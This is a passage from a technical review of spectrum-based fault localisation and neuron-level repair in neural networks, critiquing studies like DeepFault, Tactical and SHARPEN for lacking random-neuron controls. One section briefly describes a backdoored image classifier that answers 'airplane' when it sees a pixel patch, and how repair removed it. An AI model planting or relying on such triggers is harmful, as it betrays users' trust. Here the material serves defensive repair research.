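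The same problem affects the correlations of 0.90 to 1 that Hashemifar and colleagues report between covering the chosen pathways and detecting faults. If both quantities measure how often images activate the same neurons, one across all altered images and the other across only the misclassified ones, they should agree closely anyway.

NP-SBFL causes more misclassifications, but most of its advantage comes from the way it alters the images. DeepFault and the pathway version with ordinary ascent used the same step size and limit on CIFAR-10, so they give the best comparison of the neurons themselves. Exciting the pathway neurons fooled the network five percentage points more often with Tarantula and 18 points more often with Ochiai, although it also involved more neurons. Exciting the same neurons in stages added 29 points with Tarantula and 39 with Ochiai.

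The multi-stage version also changes the images more. On MNIST, the largest pixel change averaged 44 to 47 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 25 for DeepFault, and the total change was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The listed limit for MNIST is 0.6%, which must apply to each step rather than to the finished image.

Hashemifar and colleagues also tried the multi-stage version on four other datasets, where the networks still classified between 20% and 43% of the altered images correctly. On FER2013, a dataset of facial expressions, the largest pixel change averaged 158 brightness levels, more than half the range from black to white. None of these experiments tested randomly chosen neurons for comparison, and a method that alters images this strongly might fool the networks whichever neurons it excites.

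### What fooling the network shows

In the original networks, raising the outputs of the top-ranked neurons usually changed the answer more often than raising those of random neurons. This makes the ranking useful for generating difficult test images. Eniser and colleagues conclude that the neurons they identified are "actually suspicious" and therefore insufficiently trained, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because raising a neuron's output can change the answer even if none of its weights is wrong.

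The loop detector from the earlier example illustrates the difference. It scores high because the network mistakes 4s with a closed top for 9s. Exciting it on an ordinary 4 means changing pixels so that the top looks more closed. The network may then classify the image as a 9, which is a reasonable label if the change is large enough. Similarly, when Rashedi and Schupp repeated the alteration ten times on an MNIST network with 0 as the target class, the original digits became hard to recognise and began to look more like a 0.

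DeepFault's ranking should beat random choice even in a well-trained network that only makes mistakes on ambiguous images. Among images of 4s, the neurons that are active mainly when the network is wrong will often be ones that support other digits, so exciting them pushes the answer away from 4. A random choice also includes neurons that support 4, and exciting those strengthens the correct answer.

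A stronger control would use neurons that have just as much influence on the answer but low suspiciousness scores. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the output neuron for 4 leads the one for 9 by 2.0. Four neurons in the last hidden layer have these invented weights:

| Neuron responds to | Score | Weight into 4 | Weight into 9 | Change in the lead if its output rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
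| Closed loop | high | −0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| Rounded top | low | −1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Open top | low | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Stroke thickness | low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Raising the loop neuron's output by 1 turns the lead of 2.0 into a deficit of 0.5, so the network's answer becomes 9. Raising the rounded-top neuron's output by 1 has exactly the same effect, but that neuron has a low score because hardly any 4s have a rounded top, so it is inactive in nearly all the tests. A random choice from the three neurons other than the loop neuron would change the answer to 9 only one time in three. This comparison makes the loop neuron's high score look informative, even though the loop neuron does no better than the rounded-top neuron and every weight in the table could be correct.

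To run this control on a real network, an experimenter would pair each top-ranked neuron with a low-scoring one from the same layer that affects the answer as strongly and is as easily excited by a small change to the pixels. The experimenter would then alter the same images by the same amount to excite each neuron. If exciting the low-scoring neurons fooled the network equally often, the scores would have added nothing beyond picking out influential neurons.

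A simpler check is to randomly reassign "pass" and "fail" among the images of each class, recalculate the scores, and excite the new top-k neurons. The shuffled ranking would keep each formula's preference for neurons that are often or rarely active, but lose any connection with the real mistakes. If the resulting inputs fooled the network as often as those from the real ranking, knowing which tests failed would not have helped.

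Neither DeepFault's nor NP-SBFL's experiments include such a control. Even if the top-ranked neurons clearly outperformed one, that would only show that the scores identify neurons with a special role in the network's mistakes. To find out whether those neurons' weights are wrong, an experimenter has to change the weights and see whether the network makes fewer mistakes.

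## Does changing the top-ranked neurons help more than changing random ones?

If the top-ranked neurons have badly set weights, better values for those weights should correct mistakes. Eniser and colleagues imply this when they write that the weights of high-scoring neurons "need further calibration". An experimenter can test the claim by repairing the network through the chosen neurons alone and comparing the result with repairs elsewhere:

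```
for each group of k neurons: top-ranked, bottom-ranked, many random groups
    search for better weights in this group, leaving all others fixed
        (same number of attempts for every group)
    count the failures on new tests
```

Unlike recall on planted faults, this test also works for badly trained networks, and any neuron counts as a correct pick if the search can correct the mistakes by changing its weights. The random groups are essential because a search that can change many weights may succeed with almost any group of neurons.

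For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has one input and no bias, and a planted fault doubles its incoming weight. Its output is always twice what it should be. Halving its outgoing weights cancels the fault exactly, and those are the incoming weights of neurons in the next layer. A search that may change only those non-faulty neurons can therefore remove every failure.

### Tactical's repair trial

Lyu and colleagues repaired 18 controllers. They chose the neurons using the positive differential criterion and the Tarantula formula, which had located the most planted faults. The repair tool ContrRep then searched for new values for all of these neurons' weights. It uses differential evolution, which combines candidate solutions to create new ones and keeps the better ones, in this case those that passed the most tests. With 40 candidates and 50 generations, it could try about 2,000 versions of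 each controller.

Twelve of the controllers had planted faults. The other six were faulty because they were poorly trained. To get them, Lyu and colleagues tried different training algorithms and network sizes until they had a controller that failed some of its tests. The table gives the share of tests each controller passed before repair.

| System | One planted fault | Two | Three | Poorly trained |
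|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 85% | 29% | 82% | 89% and 55% |
| Engine fuel | 34% | 83% | 41% | 60% and 53% |
| Water tank | 79% | 61% | 30% | 66% |
| Steam condenser | 82% | 12% | 17% | 85% |

After repair, all 18 controllers passed every test. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the neurons Tactical identifies are useful for repair. But they did not repair random or bottom-ranked neurons for comparison, so although changing the listed neurons was enough, changing others might have worked just as well.

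The condenser results give one reason to suspect this. The three condenser controllers with planted faults come from the network with four layers of 15 neurons. On that network, positive differential located planted faults no better than chance, probably because all the neurons were tied. ContrRep still repaired all three controllers, including one that had passed only 12% of its tests. Either the lists happened to contain the right neurons, or the search could repair these controllers by changing other neurons.

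Lyu and colleagues don't say how many neurons they repaired. If they repaired a fifth of the candidates, the largest share in their recall experiment, the search could change 135 weights across nine neurons in this network, which gives it a lot of freedom to satisfy 100 tests.

The 100% also appears to have been measured on the same tests that guided the search, so the repaired controllers may fail on other inputs. Even if they passed 100 new tests, that would only rule out failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

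Comparing the top-ranked neurons with random ones would need a harder task than this one, because if every repair succeeds, good and bad lists of neurons give the same result. With fewer neurons or a shorter search, some repairs would fail, and the top-ranked neurons could then do better than random ones.

### A comparison with random and bottom-ranked neurons

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, compared changing top-ranked neurons with changing random ones for their repair tool, SHARPEN. The tool ranks neurons by Shapley value instead of Tarantula or a similar formula. Shapley value is a measure from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. Each participant's share is the amount it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join.

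SHARPEN estimates each neuron's Shapley value for the same input in the faulty network and in a clean copy. It first selects the layers where the values differ most on average, then the neurons in those layers with the largest differences. It then searches for a repair with CMA-ES, a method that learns which weights to change together.

The comparison covers three problems. In the first, called a backdoor, an attacker has trained an image classifier to answer "airplane" whenever a certain patch of pixels appears. In the second, small changes to images fool a classifier into the same answer. In the third, a network that predicts income from census data treats people differently by race. The table shows how much of each problem the repair removed.

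| Problem | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Bottom-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Altered images | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

The backdoor originally worked on 97% of images with the patch. Repairing the top-ranked neurons reduced this to less than 1%, while repairing random neurons barely changed it. Accuracy fell by about 3% or less in all nine cases.

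The search therefore could not repair the image classifiers by changing just any neurons. In the census network, however, repairing random neurons removed more than a third of the unfairness. Without the random control, a ranking that achieved the same reduction could have looked useful. Like the census network, Tactical's controllers are plain feed-forward networks, so random repairs might work fairly well on them too.

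Sun and colleagues do not report how many random groups they tried or whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, so part of SHARPEN's advantage may come from choosing the right layers. SHARPEN also has information that SBFL lacks, since Tarantula needs only the faulty network and its test results. A developer who still has a clean copy from before an attack could restore it instead of repairing the faulty network.

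The number of neurons also affected the result. On the backdoor problem, SHARPEN did best with 20 neurons. Sun and colleagues suggest that smaller groups leave out neurons needed for the repair, while larger ones make the search harder.

### When random neurons catch up

A ranking can also lose its advantage as the group grows. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) studied this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They used neurons to predict hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact, but did not change any neurons. Their score, which is again not an SBFL formula, measures how much a neuron's average contribution differs between questions the model answers truthfully and questions it answers falsely. A simple classifier then reads the selected neurons just before the model starts its answer and predicts whether the answer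 will be false.

For group sizes from 4 to 256, the researchers drew 250 random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer as the top-ranked group. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the top-ranked neurons beat the random average for every model and size, with the largest lead in the smallest groups. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it in groups of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and, slightly, up to 128 for Llama, but never for Qwen.

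In groups of several thousand neurons, changing random ones helped slightly more than changing the top-ranked ones. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, on the dataset used to rank the neurons. This time the random neurons came from all layers, and the figures are averages over 50 draws.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
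| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low score but highly variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

For groups of this size, changing the top-ranked neurons worked no better than changing random ones. It did work far better than changing the bottom-ranked ones, so a comparison with those alone would have made the ranking look valuable. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in later layers carry overlapping information. If so, a random group can do as well when it is large enough to include some informative neurons.

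Neurons whose activity correlates with mistakes may still be of little use for correcting them. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations in four open-source models on medical questions. Their classifier detected hallucinations with an area under the curve of 0.77 to 0.86. But when they steered the neurons most associated with hallucination, by changing the neurons' activity directly, they could not reliably control the models' behaviour. Adjusting weights might work better than steering.

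Experiments that change neurons can also use layer-matched controls. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares switching off the 1,000 top-ranked neurons of a multilingual language model with switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. The same design would suit a trial that repairs the neurons Tarantula ranks highest.

### Suspiciousness scores and gradients

Another way to judge a ranking is to compare it with a different method of choosing what to repair. Arachne and a later tool, *NeuRecover* (2022), choose weights partly by the gradient of the cost function. For a weight into an output neuron, this gradient is:

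```
gradient = (change in cost per unit of the output neuron's value)
           · (output of the hidden neuron)
```

Suppose a network mistakes a 4 for a 9, and the loss rises by 0.6 for each unit added to the output neuron for 9. If a hidden neuron has an output of 2, its weight into that output neuron has a gradient of 1.2. Lowering the weight by 0.1 would reduce the loss by about 0.12. The gradient shows which way to change the weight, which a suspiciousness score does not. But if the hidden neuron's output is 0, the gradient is 0, so this method also misses neurons that should have been active.

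Sohn and colleagues make a weaker claim about Arachne's selection than Eniser and colleagues make about DeepFault's. They expect that changing the weights Arachne selects will probably affect the network's behaviour, possibly in the right direction.

Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, come closest to a direct comparison. They repaired classifiers that treat groups of people unequally, for example by recognising gender less accurately for one group than for another. Two of their methods use the same kind of repair search but select different parts of the network:

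- FairMOON ranks neurons with D* and exponent 3, and repairs the top 15%.
- FairArachne selects weights into the output layer with Arachne's two measures, the gradient and the effect on the output.

Openja and colleagues ran each method 30 times on every network because the search is partly random. FairMOON did well on VGG16, a large image classifier, when that network was trained on the FairFace portrait dataset. It sometimes matched or slightly beat FairFLRep, the researchers' own gradient-based method. It did much worse on two other portrait datasets, UTKFace and CelebA. It also left LeNet-5, a much smaller classifier, considerably less fair on FairFace than before the repair.

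FairArachne failed too when Openja and colleagues used it to try to reduce differences between age groups on CelebA, making the networks less fair on all four of their measures. Their own method was more consistent than either, which they attribute to the fact that it accounts for fairness both when selecting weights and when repairing them.

These results don't settle whether SBFL or gradients are better for choosing what to repair. FairMOON uses D* with exponent 3, which was one of the weaker formulas in earlier experiments, so Tarantula might have done better. The SBFL and gradient methods also give the search different numbers of weights to change, which alone could affect the result. No method in the comparison repairs randomly selected neurons, so it is unclear how much D* contributed even where FairMOON succeeded.

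### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied Tarantula, Ochiai or D* to the neurons of a language model or another transformer. The closest work is *SEDATE* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to aggressive text. It computes the average number of times per text that each neuron's output is above 0, separately for a collection of aggressive texts and a collection of other texts. Among the neurons that are more active on aggressive text, it selects those with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose activity is split least evenly between the two collections.

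This selection may amount to Tarantula under another name. Entropy applies to shares that add up to 1. If the two rates are divided by their sum, the share for aggressive text is:

```
share = aggressive rate / (aggressive rate + other rate)
```

This is Tarantula's formula, with aggressive texts in place of failing tests. If one neuron has rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and another has rates of 0.09 and 0.01, their shares are 0.75 and 0.90, and their entropies are 0.81 and 0.47 bits. The second neuron ranks first by either measure, because entropy falls as the share rises from 0.5 to 1. The ranking would then also tend to favor rarely active neurons, as Tarantula does.

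*SEDATE* still differs from SBFL in two ways. A neuron can add to its count many times within one text, whereas a hit spectrum counts each test once. Also, a high score in *SEDATE* means a neuron responds more to aggressive text, which is not evidence of a mistake.

Applying SBFL itself to a language model would first require a suitable way to define when a neuron is active. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens, so a neuron has many outputs per answer, as it does during a controller's run. A threshold of 0 is also harder to justify than for ReLU. In the models that Derogar Odolou and colleagues studied, a neuron's output is the product of two values and can be strongly negative, so a neuron that counts as inactive can still have a large effect, as with tanh.
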